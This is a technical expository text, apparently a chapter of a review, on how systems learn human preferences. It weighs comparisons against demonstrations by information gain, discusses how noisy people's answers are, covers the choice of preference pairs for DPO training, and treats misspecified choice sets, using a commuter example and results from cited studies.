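Suppose the commuter's effort in answering counts as 0.3 bits and the system has only one question to ask her. It should ask once, because the first answer provides 0.47 bits, but not repeat the question, because a second answer would add only 0.21. Somebody still has to decide how many bits a minute of her time is worth. The team tuned this rate on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others, for whom the rule came close to the best stopping point. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, later extended the automatic choice of questions to rankings and to comparisons answered on a scale.

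### Simpler choices in a health survey

Economists can use discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between described options, to measure whether β itself changes with the question.

Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to five versions of a survey. Each person made 21 choices between two health states, each described by five attributes such as mobility and pain. In some versions, the two states had the same level on three of the attributes. Their measure of consistency multiplies the value of every option, so it plays the role of β.

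Holding three attributes equal raised β by 30% and cut the share of people who gave up during the choices from 13.7% to 9.6%. It also removed the warm-up effect in the first few choices. When purple shading was also added, darker for worse health, β was more than 60% higher than in the plain version and 7.3% of people gave up. Some of the extra consistency may reflect the colours more than people's views about health, because shading is an easy cue to follow.

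More consistent answers do not always give more information. Near a tie, information grows with the square of β, so a 30% rise in β multiplies it by 1.69. But if three of the five attributes are equal in every question, each attribute varies in only two out of five questions on average. By this rough estimate, each answer in the simpler survey gave about 0.68 times as much information about an attribute's weight as an answer in the harder survey, and each answer in the version with purple shading gave about the same amount as in the harder survey.

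Lower dropout also matters because the people who give up differ from those who finish. In the plain version, those who gave up had an average age of 55, against 48 for those who finished, and 55% of them had a low level of education, against 32%. Jonker and colleagues used recruitment quotas to keep the finished samples representative. Without such quotas, hard questions would leave the asker knowing less about the objectives of older and less educated people. Simpler questions also make shortcuts less useful. Somebody who always picks the state with less pain has to consider something else when the pain is the same in both.

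The experiment varied how many differences people had to weigh, not how close the options were in overall value. Two states that share three attributes may well be closer in value than two that share none, yet people chose between them more consistently. In the parking survey, answers to the lopsided pairs, which were designed for about 92% agreement, were noisier than answers to the standard pairs. These experiments support asking simple questions, but give much weaker support to the idea that widening the gap in value is enough to make answers reliable.

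### Easy and hard pairs for training language models

Language model developers also have to decide which comparisons to use, but they do so after collecting thousands of pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), assigns every response an implicit reward, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. DPO then replaces z in the Bradley-Terry formula with the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability of the label.

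Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, concluded that difficult pairs harm the trained model. They trained on half the data, measured the loss on each pair in the other half, and classed high-loss pairs as difficult. Dropping the difficult half of the data gave better results than training on all of it.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead kept the tenth of the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. Training with DPO on these pairs matched or beat training on the full data for all four of their datasets. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, measured difficulty by the difference between language models' ratings of the two responses. They argue that pairs with a small margin do harm under DPO but help under a different loss.

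All three teams used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs labelled by language models. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed rival model. The last column corrects for the judges' tendency to favour long answers. The teams used different judges, so the figures are comparable only within a study.

| Study and starting model | Pairs used for training | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
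|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | All | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| | Easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| Qi and colleagues, Tulu 3 8B | All | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| | Random tenth | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| | Hardest tenth | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| | Tenth picked by the easy-pair method | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | All | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| | Easiest half | 30.4% | 8.9% |
| | All, with the hardest 12% under a different loss | 36.7% | 14.4% |

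The hardest tenth of the data beat a random tenth by two percentage points on UltraFeedback and by about one point on each of the other three datasets. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so any one of these differences could be chance, although the hardest tenth did better on all four datasets. When Qi and colleagues trained separate reward models, the hardest tenth had a higher overall score than the full data on only one of the four.

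The benefit of dropping difficult pairs looks larger, but it replicated poorly. When Pang and colleagues repeated the method, the raw win rate nearly doubled while the length-corrected rate fell slightly, which suggests the gain came mostly from longer answers. Gao and colleagues list a tendency towards longer responses as a limitation. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method reached a length-corrected win rate of only 3.3%, against 19.5% for ordinary DPO.

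### Hard for the model or hard for the judge

Different definitions of difficulty cannot explain why Gao and colleagues disagree with Qi and colleagues, because their definitions are nearly the same. Loss rises as the gap falls, so gaps of 2, 0 and −2 give losses of 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. If the same model calculates both, the two measures rank the pairs in the same order of difficulty, and the two teams kept opposite ends of the same list. The teams used different scoring models, but Gao and colleagues found that different models learned the pairs in much the same order, and Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different sets of scoring models.

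The amount of data is a more likely explanation. Gao and colleagues kept half of the pairs and found that keeping far fewer also hurt performance, because it left only the simplest ones. Qi and colleagues tested the easy-pair method with a tenth of the pairs. They also describe the method differently from the original, as a preference for large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, so they may not have tested quite the same method.

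Sorting the pairs by rating gives a different order. Pang and colleagues drew 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three bands of rating margin, and DPO did best when trained on the widest margins and worst on the narrowest. Qi and colleagues got the opposite result with roughly the same number of pairs, a tenth of the same dataset. Pang and colleagues report that rating margins correlate with the loss, but Gao and colleagues found that the margins overlapped heavily between their easy, medium and difficult groups. Whether a method works can also depend on the measure used. When Pang and colleagues used the margin from a reward model instead of the ratings, their method's length-corrected win rate fell from 14.4% to 7.1%, below that of ordinary DPO.

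A high loss also doesn't distinguish pairs that are hard for the model from pairs that are hard for the judge. Gao and colleagues looked at examples near the 60th percentile of loss, where the performance of Mistral 7B, another small model, began to decline. The labels were correct. In one example, the prompt asked for the sum of two long numbers, and the rejected response got it wrong. Anyone with a calculator would pick the right response every time, so the question is easy for a judge even though the model could not predict the answer. The information-gain criterion favours such questions, but a filter based on loss discards them along with the true ties.

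Training on only the easiest half of the pairs lowered Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Some of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. When Gao and colleagues kept 60% of the pairs instead of half, the score recovered to 28.6%. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, as one would expect if many of the pairs were hard only for small models. The strongest current models are far larger than any of these, so there may be little reason to drop such pairs when training them.

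Qi and colleagues justify their preference for small gaps partly by the entropy of the predicted choice, which is highest when the gap is zero. But this entropy measures only the robot's uncertainty about the choice. Information gain also subtracts the judge's own uncertainty, and leaving that term out is what makes volume removal favour identical options.

### Wrong labels

Labelling errors could also make difficult pairs harmful. Gao and colleagues found some clear mistakes among the pairs with the highest loss. In one, the question was whether a sentence followed from a passage about World Cup tickets, and an excited ramble about passports was labelled better than the answer "Yes."

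To test whether mistakes explained the harm, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs and saw no improvement. This is a weak test because reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. Ordinary noise never makes more than half of the labels wrong, even when the two options are exactly tied.

A better test is to reverse only the labels that a separate reward model identified as mistakes. This raised Mistral's win rate from 12.5% to 13.1%, whereas training on the easiest half of the pairs raised it to 28.9%. Label errors therefore seem to explain little of the benefit of dropping difficult pairs, assuming the reward model can recognise those errors.

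Wrong labels should matter more for Qi and colleagues, because they rank pairs by the signed gap and so first select the pairs whose labels conflict most with the scoring model's scores. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs with the smallest gaps reached 62.8% accuracy. Training on the 10% with the smallest gaps gave 70.6%, and training on a random 10% gave 68.8%. The smaller sample may explain part of the lower accuracy at 5%, but many wrong labels among the pairs with the very smallest gaps would produce the same pattern.

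### A different loss for close pairs

Pang and colleagues blame DPO's loss function, which depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making both responses less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Pang and colleagues argue it is especially common when the two responses are similar.

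They therefore applied DPO only to pairs with a rating margin of at least 0.5, in order from easy to hard. They used supervised fine-tuning on the other 7,387 pairs, which makes the chosen response more probable and ignores the rejected one. This produced the highest AlpacaEval scores in their study, but Llama 3 8B's win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, was 16.6%, compared with 20.4% under ordinary DPO.

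Likelihood displacement may not be the main reason for the gain. Pang and colleagues also tried three modified losses meant to prevent it, and all three gave length-corrected win rates below 5%, about half the rate for ordinary DPO. A simpler explanation is that when two responses are about equally good, the label reveals little about what the judge values, but the chosen response still serves as a demonstration of an acceptable answer.

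After DPO on 2,000 pairs with tied ratings, Llama 3 8B did worse than before training and Mistral 7B did only slightly better, which fits the first part of this explanation. The chosen responses also have limited value as demonstrations. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that about half of all pairs went to supervised fine-tuning, Llama's win rate fell to 2.6%, compared with 10.2% before any preference training.

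## When does a comparison reveal more than a demonstration?

The system can watch the commuter drive to work instead of asking her questions. Roboticists have usually expected a demonstration like this to reveal more than a comparison, because it is a choice among everything the person could have done. Suppose the city has 1,000 routes, no two are equally good to her, and she never makes a mistake. A single drive then shows that she prefers her route to the other 999. Without any assumptions about what makes a route good, it would take at least 999 comparisons to establish this, because every other route has to lose at least once.

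A system that describes routes by a few attributes needs far fewer answers than one that treats each route separately, since each answer is also evidence about pairs the person hasn't compared. Even so, a flawless demonstration shows that the chosen route is at least as good as every available alternative. Jeon and colleagues explain that a comparison rules out the objectives under which the rejected route is better, while a demonstration does this for every route the person could have taken but didn't. This argument weakens when people make mistakes, and if they make enough of them, a comparison can reveal more than a demonstration.

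### Demonstrations early, comparisons late

Jeon and colleagues let a program choose between the two formats as it learned how much a simulated person valued red, green and blue in the cells of 25-by-25 coloured grids. Before each of ten requests, the program estimated how many candidate objectives would remain after a demonstration and after a comparison, and it requested whichever would leave fewer. The team repeated this for 50 true objectives, then measured how much value the program lost when it used what it had learned to act in four new grids.

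Demonstrations ruled out many objectives at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually ruled out more. The program that could use both requested demonstrations early and comparisons later. It lost less value than a program limited to demonstrations and needed fewer requests than one limited to comparisons.

Optimal demonstrations reveal nothing more once all the objectives that still fit the data have the same best path between every start and goal. A comparison can still distinguish between those objectives, because it can include two suboptimal paths that they rank differently.

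Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, found the same limit in a grid of six cells. Comparisons left the smallest range of possible objectives, followed by corrections to the robot's path, then demonstrations, then emergency stops. They say this is because comparisons can put all the paths in order, whereas demonstrations only place the best path above the rest. This describes what each format can eventually reveal, not what one answer reveals. With ten routes, one flawless demonstration identifies the best, but putting all ten in order can take 22 comparisons or more.

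Two features of Jeon and colleagues' experiment limit how far its results apply to real people. The simulated person never made a mistake, which corresponds to an infinite β. The program also scored a demonstration by the average number of objectives it would leave possible, but scored a comparison by whichever answer would leave more. If the best available pair splits the objectives 70 to 30, the comparison is scored as leaving 70% of them, although the average is 58%. This rule makes comparisons look somewhat less useful than they are.

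### Why watching should come before asking

Bıyık and colleagues developed DemPref, a method in which a robot uses demonstrations to form an initial belief about the objective and then chooses comparison questions by expected information gain. They proved that this order yields at least as much information, on average, as asking the questions first and adding the demonstrations afterwards.

Suppose the commuter never errs and would accept up to w extra minutes to avoid the motorway, where w is equally likely to be 2, 6, 10 or 14. The system then has two bits to learn. Her quiet road takes eight minutes longer than the motorway, so her drive shows whether w is above 8. If she takes the quiet road, w must be 10 or 14, and the system can ask whether she would still take it if it were 12 minutes slower than the motorway. Her answer shows which value is right, so the system has learned both bits.

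If the system asks first, its most informative question is about a difference of eight minutes. Her drive then adds no information, so the system learns only one bit in total. If it plans ahead and asks about a difference of four minutes instead, it still learns only 1.5 bits on average.

The proof splits the total information into what the demonstration provides and what the answers add. The first part is the same in either order. A robot that has already seen the demonstration can still ask any question it would have asked without it, so the answer to its best question adds at least as much on average.

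This reasoning needs several assumptions:

- The person gives the same demonstrations whenever the robot collects them, and the robot has no say in what they contain.
- Each response depends only on the person's objective and the request, and not on earlier responses.
- The robot has the right model of the person's choices, including β. The theorem assumes the Boltzmann rule for demonstrations.
- If questions have a cost, it depends only on the question.

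The proof is also weaker for a series of questions than for a single one. It assumes that the series chosen after the demonstration is at least as informative as the one chosen without it. That would be true if the robot planned the whole series optimally, but DemPref picks each question for its immediate value, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee the best series.

The theorem compares two orderings of the same requests, so it does not show that a demonstration is worth more than a comparison, or that a robot with no demonstrations should ask for one.

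### What DemPref gained from demonstrations

Bıyık and colleagues first measured how many comparisons a demonstration could replace, and found that one saved between 10 and 25. They simulated a car on a highway, a spacecraft landing on the moon and a Fetch robot reaching for a target, and checked how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction. With one demonstration, 10 comparisons gave as close a match as 30 comparisons alone did for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for reaching.

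The conditions favoured demonstrations. An optimiser with access to the true objective produced them, so they were much better than most people's would be. The robot chose its comparisons by volume removal, which tends to offer nearly identical options. Extra demonstrations also helped less reliably than the first. Starting with three instead of one helped in the landing task and early in the driving task, but it slowed learning in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to give.

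DemPref also only partly treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible paths. Its formula for the initial belief gives more weight to objectives under which the demonstrated path has a high value, but it omits the Boltzmann rule's denominator, a sum over possible paths, even though that sum differs from one objective to another.

The team then tested the order itself, with 100 random objectives in each of four simulated tasks. The robot received one demonstration, the best path in a stored set of 500,000 possible questions, and asked up to 15 questions. Its estimates were consistently but only slightly better when the demonstration came first. Leaving the demonstration out made them worse by a much larger amount, especially after the first few questions. The team used a single demonstration because the order mattered even less with more of them.

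Fifteen people also trained a physical Fetch robot in two ways. In one, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and in the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues had chosen these numbers because both methods learned about equally well from a simulated user. But the real participants thought the robot accomplished the task better after the second method, and they preferred to use that method for a similar task in future (p < 0.05 for both). They did not find it significantly easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

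Four extra demonstrations helped less than 15 comparisons, probably in part because many participants had struggled to control the arm. Another likely reason is that the robots trained only on demonstrations often learned to avoid the obstacle above all else. In a test where the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training, some did not reach for the target. The study shows that comparisons can be a good substitute for further demonstrations, but it cannot separate the effect of noise from the effects of skill and the new test layout.

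### How noise reverses the order

Ghosal and colleagues isolated the effect of noise by giving simulated people the same β in every format. The task was to learn the values of four tile colours on a 10-by-10 grid. For each β, they calculated the expected information gain from the best demonstration request, chosen from all starting squares, and from the best comparison, chosen from all pairs of paths. Demonstrations were more informative when β was high, and comparisons when it was low.

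A comparison can reveal more than a demonstration because a noisy demonstrator often does something that reveals little, and a well-chosen comparison leaves out such behaviour. In the earlier city with 500 motorway routes and 500 quiet ones, where w was either 2 or 10 and β was 0.5, a drive and a comparison each yielded 0.473 bits. Suppose the city adds 1,000 mixed routes that take 23 minutes and avoid half of the motorway. Under the Boltzmann rule, a commuter takes a mixed route on 39% of mornings whether w is 2 or 10, so that choice reveals nothing about w. A drive now yields only 0.29 bits, but a comparison between the motorway and a quiet road still yields 0.473.

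At β = 2, the commuter takes a mixed route on fewer than 4% of mornings. The drive then yields 0.96 bits and the comparison almost exactly one. In this city, the demonstration reveals nearly as much as the comparison when noise is low, but never more, because there is only one thing to find out. A demonstration can reveal more only if there is also uncertainty about what matters to her.

### A worked example with two attributes

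To study both effects, Ghosal and colleagues built a small example with adjustable numbers. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of commuter. One likes motorways, one dislikes them, one likes scenery and one dislikes it, and none cares about anything else. The system needs two bits of information to identify a commuter's kind.

The city has 24 routes, 12 for motorway use and 12 for scenery. One of the motorway routes uses the motorway as much as possible and another avoids it completely. Each is worth 2 to the commuter it suits and −2 to the commuter with the opposite taste. The other ten, five mildly pro-motorway and five mildly anti-motorway, are worth 1 or −1 in the same way. All 12 motorway routes are worth 0.5 to a commuter who cares only about scenery. The 12 scenery routes follow the same pattern.

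With β at 0.5, a commuter takes her favourite route on only 9% of mornings. If the system sees her take the extreme motorway route, the probability that she likes motorways rises from 25% to 48%. The probability that she dislikes them falls to 7%, and the other two kinds have 23% each. That leaves 1.74 of the original two bits, a gain of 0.264. If she takes a mild route, the gain is only 0.078. She takes one of the four extreme routes 19% of the time and a mild one 81% of the time, so the expected gain from a demonstration is

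0.19 × 0.264 + 0.81 × 0.078 = 0.113 bits.

Suppose she instead compares the extreme motorway route with the one that avoids motorways. If she cares about motorways, the scaled gap is 4β = 2, and her answer yields 0.473 bits about whether she likes or dislikes them. If she cares about scenery, she answers at random. The system assigns the two cases equal probability, so the expected gain is half of 0.473, or 0.24 bits, which is twice the gain from the demonstration.

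When β is 3, the commuter takes her favourite route on 72% of mornings. Seeing her take an extreme route yields 1.83 bits, and a demonstration yields 1.55 bits on average. The comparison can yield at most 0.5 bits, because half of all commuters have no preference between the two routes.

| β | Demonstration (bits) | Comparison of opposite motorway routes (bits) | Best comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
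| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Ghosal and colleagues analyse only comparisons between opposite extremes of one attribute, which they note gives a lower bound on how much comparisons can reveal. Demonstrations reveal more than these comparisons once β passes about 1.2. When β is above 0.9, however, comparing the extreme motorway route with the extreme scenic one reveals more than comparing extremes of one attribute. Every commuter has a preference between these two routes. Those who like motorways or dislike scenery tend to pick the first, and the other two kinds tend to pick the second. This comparison reveals more than a demonstration until β is about 1.6. Which type of feedback reveals more therefore depends on how well the asker chooses the pair as well as on how noisy the person is.

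### More attributes or more mediocre options

Demonstrations have a greater advantage over comparisons when there are more attributes. If there are four attributes instead of two, each with its own 12 routes and two opposite tastes, the system starts with three bits to learn. At β = 3, a demonstration then reveals 1.80 bits, up from 1.55, while the best comparison reveals 0.48, down from 0.95. A comparison of two routes can involve at most two of the attributes, and the asker has to guess which ones, whereas a demonstrator shows which attribute matters. If there is only one attribute, the asker already knows what to ask about, and Ghosal and colleagues show that the comparison is then better at every β.

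Adding mediocre options favours comparisons. If every five mild routes in the original city are replaced with 100, a demonstration at β = 3 yields only 0.91 bits, slightly less than the best comparison. Each mild route is much less attractive than the favourite, but there are so many that she usually takes one of them. The comparison is unaffected because the asker doesn't show her those routes.

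These two effects also explain why demonstrations can be best early and comparisons later, even when people are noisy. At the start, a demonstration from the commuter yielded much more information than a comparison. Suppose the system has since learned that she cares about motorways, but has not learned whether she likes them. At β = 3, another drive would yield 0.90 bits, while a comparison between the two extreme motorway routes would yield nearly one bit. The commuter is as noisy as before, but she no longer has to show which attribute matters.

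### Noise does not always favour comparisons

In the limit of very small β, the information from both formats can be worked out in general. Let d be the difference in value between two options, and Var(d) the variance of that difference across the objectives the asker considers possible. To a close approximation, a comparison of the two options yields

β² Var(d) / (8 ln 2) bits.

A demonstration yields β²/(4 ln 2) times the average of Var(d) over all pairs of options, including pairs of an option with itself. With many options, the best comparison reveals more than a demonstration if Var(d) for the best pair is more than twice this average. In the example with 24 routes, Var(d) for the best pair is about five times the average, so the best comparison yields about 2.5 times as much as the demonstration when β is close to zero.

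In one counterexample, commuters choose among three equally long routes, along the coast, through the forest or across the city centre. There are three equally likely kinds of commuter, and each values a different route at 1 and the other two at zero. Every pair of routes is equally revealing, so the asker gains nothing by choosing which pair to compare. At β = 1, a demonstration yields 0.18 bits of information and a comparison yields 0.11. As β approaches zero, the demonstration still yields a third more than the comparison.

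Even when β is low, a comparison therefore reveals more than a demonstration only if the asker can find a pair that is much more revealing than average. Finding one is plausible for driving or moving a robot arm, where most possible movements are mediocre in similar ways. It is less plausible for a short menu of distinct options that each appeal to a different kind of person. With such a menu, it is better to let the person choose from the whole list.

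### How the order theorem fits with the reversal

The theorem by Bıyık and colleagues and the calculation by Ghosal and colleagues can both be right because they concern different decisions. The theorem applies to a demonstration that the system will receive anyway. The commuter has to drive to work, so the system may as well watch her before it asks anything, even if her drive yields only 0.11 bits. But when a demonstration means that a person must spend ten minutes steering a robot arm, the asker has to decide whether to request it at all, and with a noisy person two or three comparisons may be a better use of the time.

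Ghosal and colleagues let the robot choose the starting square of a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues let the program choose both the start and the goal. The theorem does not cover these demonstrations because the robot or program requests them, much as it requests comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues themselves say that when the robot can request several kinds of information, the best order may depend on how informative and how burdensome each is.

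Even when β is high, the time and effort required can change whether a demonstration or comparisons are the better choice. In the example with two attributes, a demonstration at β = 3 yields 1.55 bits and the best single comparison 0.95. But two comparisons together yield 1.91 bits if the first sets the extreme motorway route against the extreme scenic route and the second sets the same motorway route against the route that avoids scenery. If she can answer both in the time it takes to give the demonstration, the comparisons are the better choice. Ghosal and colleagues left time and effort out of their calculations.

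They also did not test the reversal directly on people. In their study with seven participants, the two formats had different values of β because the controls were slippery. The reversal at equal β is therefore a result only about simulated people who follow the Boltzmann rule. With real people, a robot that assumes the wrong β for either format may ask for the wrong kind of response.

### Recent experiments with several formats

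Baur and colleagues compared the formats on a larger scale with MAVRL, which learns one objective from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. All the feedback was simulated. The team trained a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) on each learned objective and scored it against the true objective. Random actions score 0 and a policy trained on the true objective scores 100, so a policy can exceed 100 by chance.

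In the main experiment, the team used either one demonstration or 64 comparisons for each of three small grids, and either 32 demonstrations or 256 comparisons for the lunar landing task. In a second experiment, they allowed every format the same total number of responses, 64 in the grids and 256 in the landing task. But they capped the number of demonstrations, for example at 16 in the grids, because further ones added little.

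| Task | Demonstrations, main experiment | Comparisons, main experiment | Demonstrations, equal budget | Comparisons, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 80.4 | 59.2 | 45.4 | 59.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 80.0 | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 46.5 | 78.3 | 45.0 | 74.5 |
| Lunar landing | 115.7 | 47.5 | 115.7 | 47.5 |

In the main experiment, a single demonstration beat 64 comparisons in two of the three grids. This seems to support the older view, but the setup favoured demonstrations. The simulated demonstrators were close to expert, with a β of 10 in the grids, while the comparisons showed random stretches of behaviour, which in the grids came from an agent that moved at random. Baur and colleagues also did not try to choose revealing pairs, although in Ghosal and colleagues' analysis the main advantage of comparisons is that such pairs can be chosen.

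The second experiment makes the results from the first two grids look less certain. Scores for demonstrations there fell by about 35 points, although the learner could now have more demonstrations. The standard errors were around 10 points for both formats, so the lead of comparisons in these grids could be due to chance. The lead of comparisons in the grid with a trap and the lead of demonstrations in the landing task are much too large to be due to chance, and both appeared in both experiments.

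The feedback that leads to a better policy can also give a less accurate picture of the objective. In the grids, Baur and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true objectives, ignoring differences that cannot affect the best behaviour. Comparisons came closer to the true objective than demonstrations in all three grids and in both experiments, even where demonstrations led to the better policy. In the grid with sparse rewards, for example, the distance in the main experiment was 0.445 for comparisons and 0.456 for demonstrations, while the policy scores were 80 and 95.

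The maps of learned rewards suggest why. With demonstrations, the learner's reward estimates were certain along the expert's path but uncertain for most other cells. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but they sometimes led the learner to overvalue cells just because the agent passed through them often. Information about the expert's path may be enough to repeat it, but a learner that has to act elsewhere also needs information about the other cells.

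The number of bits a format reveals about the whole objective is therefore an imperfect guide to which format to use. Larian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about when a robot should stop collecting feedback. They found that a rule based on how much value the robot might still be losing was more reliable than one based on its remaining uncertainty about the objective, because some of that uncertainty has no effect on what the robot should do.

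Combining formats often helped, partly because it gave the learner more data. In the main experiment, a learner with all four kinds of feedback scored 95 or more in every grid. When it had to split the same total budget among them, it scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3, which is about the same as comparisons alone in the first grid and well below them in the other two. With a small budget, it may be better to collect one or two informative formats than all four.

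Some demonstrations take almost no extra effort because the person is doing the task anyway. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people assembled pizzas with a robot that could pass them ingredients, and they could press buttons to give feedback on its actions. The robot also treated each of the person's own actions as a choice among those available at that moment, on the assumption that the same preferences governed what the person did and what they wanted from the robot.

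In simulations, using both sources gave better estimates of the person's preferences than using one, and Candon and colleagues saw a similar trend with real participants. This is close to the situation the order theorem describes, because the robot sees the person's actions without asking for them. Even a noisy action is worth recording if it takes none of the person's time, as long as the robot does not treat it as an expert's.

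## What if the person cannot do the task well?

A robot can avoid treating someone as an expert by assuming a lower β. But in the account by Jeon and colleagues, β depends only on how far the person falls short of the best choice on average, not on why. A skilled driver who sometimes misses a turn and a novice who cannot merge into motorway traffic can therefore have the same β. Averaging over many drives removes the effect of the missed turns but not of the novice's lack of skill, which biases every drive in the same direction.

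### Random slips and lasting limits

Suppose the navigation system again gives equal probability to w = 2 and w = 10, with β at 0.5, and the commuter takes the quiet road five mornings in a row. If she makes a fresh choice each morning, each drive multiplies the odds in favour of w = 10 by 7.4, so after five drives they are about 22,000 to 1. If she chose the route once and kept to it out of habit, the five drives count as one choice and the odds are only 7.4 to 1. If she is the novice, she had no choice to make, so the odds should still be even.

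Lowering β does not solve the problem, because with β at 0.1 the system still reaches the same odds, only after 25 drives instead of five. If w is really 2, the novice would be happy for an autonomous car to take the motorway, and she can say so in a comparison. But at β = 0.5 each such answer divides the odds by 7.4, so it takes five answers just to undo what the system wrongly learned from her driving.

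Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show how badly the usual model, the Boltzmann rule, handles consistent behaviour. Suppose a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the robot already knows that the person wants a short walk, the rule still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's walk as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a policy, with better policies more likely, and then follow it, so each action gives evidence about what the person will do next.

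The model was tested on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. It predicted real players far better than the Boltzmann rule did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. However, the robot knew the objective in these tests, and predicting that someone will repeat a choice is easier than working out whether they like it.

### When inability looks like a preference

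*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a user who steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee. The user wants to keep the cup upright but can't, and spills most of the coffee. If the robot assumes the user could have kept the cup upright, it will infer that the user wanted to spill the coffee.

This example shows how much the robot's inference depends on the choice set it assumes. Suppose the user wants to spill either as little coffee as possible or as much as possible, and the robot considers these equally likely. Let β be 4 per cup of coffee. The user can spill three quarters of the cup or all of it, and spills three quarters. The robot applies the Boltzmann rule to whichever choice set it assumes.

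| Amounts the robot thinks the user could have spilled | Probability that the user wants to keep the coffee in the cup |
|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (the truth) | 73% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 12% |
| 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | 5% |
| 75% only | 50% |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that when a person always picks the best option available, a robot that assumes the person has more options than they do becomes overconfident and may end up certain of the wrong objective. They also prove that a robot that assumes too few options is too cautious and in the worst case learns nothing. They therefore recommend assuming a smaller choice set.

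Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) recommend the opposite in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They simulated demonstrations in four grids containing lava and measured how much value the robot lost by assuming the wrong choice set instead of the right one. When the person could give the best demonstration, assuming they had extra options worked slightly better than assuming the true choice set (an average loss of −0.04), because the demonstration was in fact better than the added options.

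But when the person could not give the best demonstration, assuming they had more options than they did led to an average loss of 0.23, compared with 0.04 for assuming they had too few. For people with limited skill, these figures favour assuming the smaller set of options, but each average comes from 24 cases that varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

The average loss was by far the largest, 2.06, when the robot assumed a set that included things the person could not do and left out some that they could. In the worst of these cases, the demonstration was the worst option in the assumed set, as in the third row of the table, and the robot learned the opposite of the person's true objective. Whatever its size, the assumed set should include some options worse than what the person did.

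People who are trying to teach a robot well seldom show it those options, so it cannot rely on waiting to see them. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user can either tilt the mug or turn it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing it turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their method instead creates poorer versions of each demonstration by adding small random deviations, using fewer joystick commands, or holding the commands steady for longer. If all of these versions spill more than the user did, the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the mug upright.

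In a test of the method, ten students used a two-axis joystick to steer a robot arm with seven joints. In one task, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the gripper's position, so the students could not demonstrate the best behaviour. In a second task, with a cup of coffee, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup, so the arm did not move as the students intended. In a third, the experimenters added random noise to the arm's motion while the students tried to stack a marker.

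A standard method, which assumed the students could have given any demonstration, learned to copy their mistakes. The new method estimated the objective more accurately and produced behaviour closer to what the students wanted. It also did better than a method that used only random deviations, and the students rated it above both other methods (p < 0.01). But it relies on the students having done their best. If someone tilted the cup slightly on purpose to pour a little out, the robot would probably learn to keep it upright.

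A robot can also assume too large a choice set when the person has overlooked an option. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world responds

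A person may have every option available and still choose badly because they are wrong about what will happen. For example, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that people tend to underestimate inertia, which leads drivers to skid on icy roads. These drivers do not want to skid, and their actions would have worked well if the world behaved as they expected.

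Suppose the commuter believes that the motorway takes 30 minutes, although it really takes 20. If w is 2, the quiet road seems six minutes better to her, and she takes it on 95% of mornings. A system that assumes she knows the true travel times will conclude that w is 12, and observing more drives will only make it more certain. A comparison corrects the error if the screen shows the true travel times, but not if it shows only the names of the roads.

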